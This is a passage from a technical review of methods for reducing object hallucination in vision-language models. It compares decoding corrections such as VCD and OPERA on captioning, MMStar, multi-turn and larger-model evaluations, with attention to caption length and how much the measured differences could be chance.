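Across the seven decoding setups on LLaVA-NeXT, the share of captions with a hallucination (CHAIR_s) correlated with recall at 0.73. The contrastive methods fit this pattern at the high end of both measures. VCD raised recall from 64.7 to 69.9 per cent and CHAIR_s from 33.0 to 42.6. Seven points are few for a correlation, and they do not show why each method has its effect.

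No method improved average MMStar accuracy on more than one of the three models. Accuracy on questions about fine visual detail suffered most consistently, rising by more than one point in only 2 of 18 cases. Other changes were erratic. AGLA, for example, raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 6.4 points in mathematics but lowered it by 10.4 in science. However, the uncorrected LLaVA-1.5 scored only 19.6 per cent in mathematics and 25.2 in science, near or below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. With 250 questions per subject, many of these differences could be due to chance. The evidence that corrections fail to improve general abilities is therefore stronger than the evidence that they damage them.

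Evaluations need to control for caption length separately. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) reduced hallucination by editing selected heads, but the average caption shrank from 61.1 to 29.6 words and recall fell from 78 to 70 per cent. Setting the same maximum length for each method did not control for length, because the edited model still wrote less within that limit.

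*Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead counts hallucinated mentions per 100 generated tokens, and its method still improved on ordinary decoding. Even this rate favours short captions, because errors become more common towards the end of a caption and a model that stops early leaves that part out.

*Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) has a better control. It stops captions early and compares each method with these shortened captions at the same recall. VCD with greedy decoding did no better than early stopping on the base model. It did worse on RLAIF-V, a version of the model trained with feedback from other AI models, where the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated was 1.75 percentage points higher than with early stopping.

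### Conversations over several turns

People often ask a model several questions about the same picture, which caption tests do not cover. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to invent a situation, such as a person with impaired vision looking for a restaurant's toilets, and ask a series of questions. Some questions concerned absent objects or relied on a false assumption, such as what a man is using to eat a cake when there is no man in the picture.

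Four corrected models were compared with the originals on 200 images. OPERA and RLAIF-V used LLaVA-1.5-7B, while REVERSE and Sentinel used versions of Qwen2.5-VL. Only RLAIF-V consistently reduced hallucination. The other three did about as well as the original models or worse.

OPERA did particularly poorly in human annotation. Annotators found an error in 98 per cent of its captions, compared with 81 per cent for the original LLaVA-1.5-7B, and the average number of errors per caption rose from 1.60 to 2.48. Longer captions do not explain these increases, because the error rates per 1,000 characters imply that captions averaged about 570 characters without OPERA and 540 with it.

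The annotators also counted wrong attributes, numbers and relations, which CHAIR ignores. This may be why OPERA looks better on CHAIR, but that explanation conflicts with the GPT-4V ratings in OPERA's own paper, which also covered such errors. For captions with OPERA, CHAIR's hallucinated share correlated at −0.29 with the number of errors that people found, so it was a poor guide to their judgement. This correlation is uncertain because it is based on only 50 images.

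The models hallucinated more when they could see their previous answers. With this history, the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated rose from about 26 per cent at the start of the conversation to between 30 and 32 per cent within the first third. Without it, the share stayed between 21 and 25 per cent after the opening turns. OPERA's penalty covers only recently generated words, so it probably cannot stop a model from building on a mistake in an earlier answer.

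### Larger and closed models

Most of these tests use open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and LLaVA-1.5 appears in nearly all of them. Bendre and colleagues' test of whether the correction targets errors covers only LLaVA-1.5-7B. *ROT* (2026) also tests a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, in a comparison with OPERA, SID and other methods.

Results from small models may not carry over to larger ones. In the multi-turn test, the larger versions of Qwen2.5-VL hallucinated more than the smallest, and the 32-billion-parameter version hallucinated most on several measures. Larger versions of InternVL2.5 and LLaVA-1.5 did about the same as smaller ones or slightly better.

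Users of closed models such as GPT-4o cannot apply these corrections, because they cannot read or change the attention weights and do not get the full set of logits that a subtraction requires. Only the company that runs the model could add OPERA, DAMRO or PAI. Where the service allows it, users can make sampling less random, which comes close to greedy decoding, the baseline that several of these methods failed to beat.
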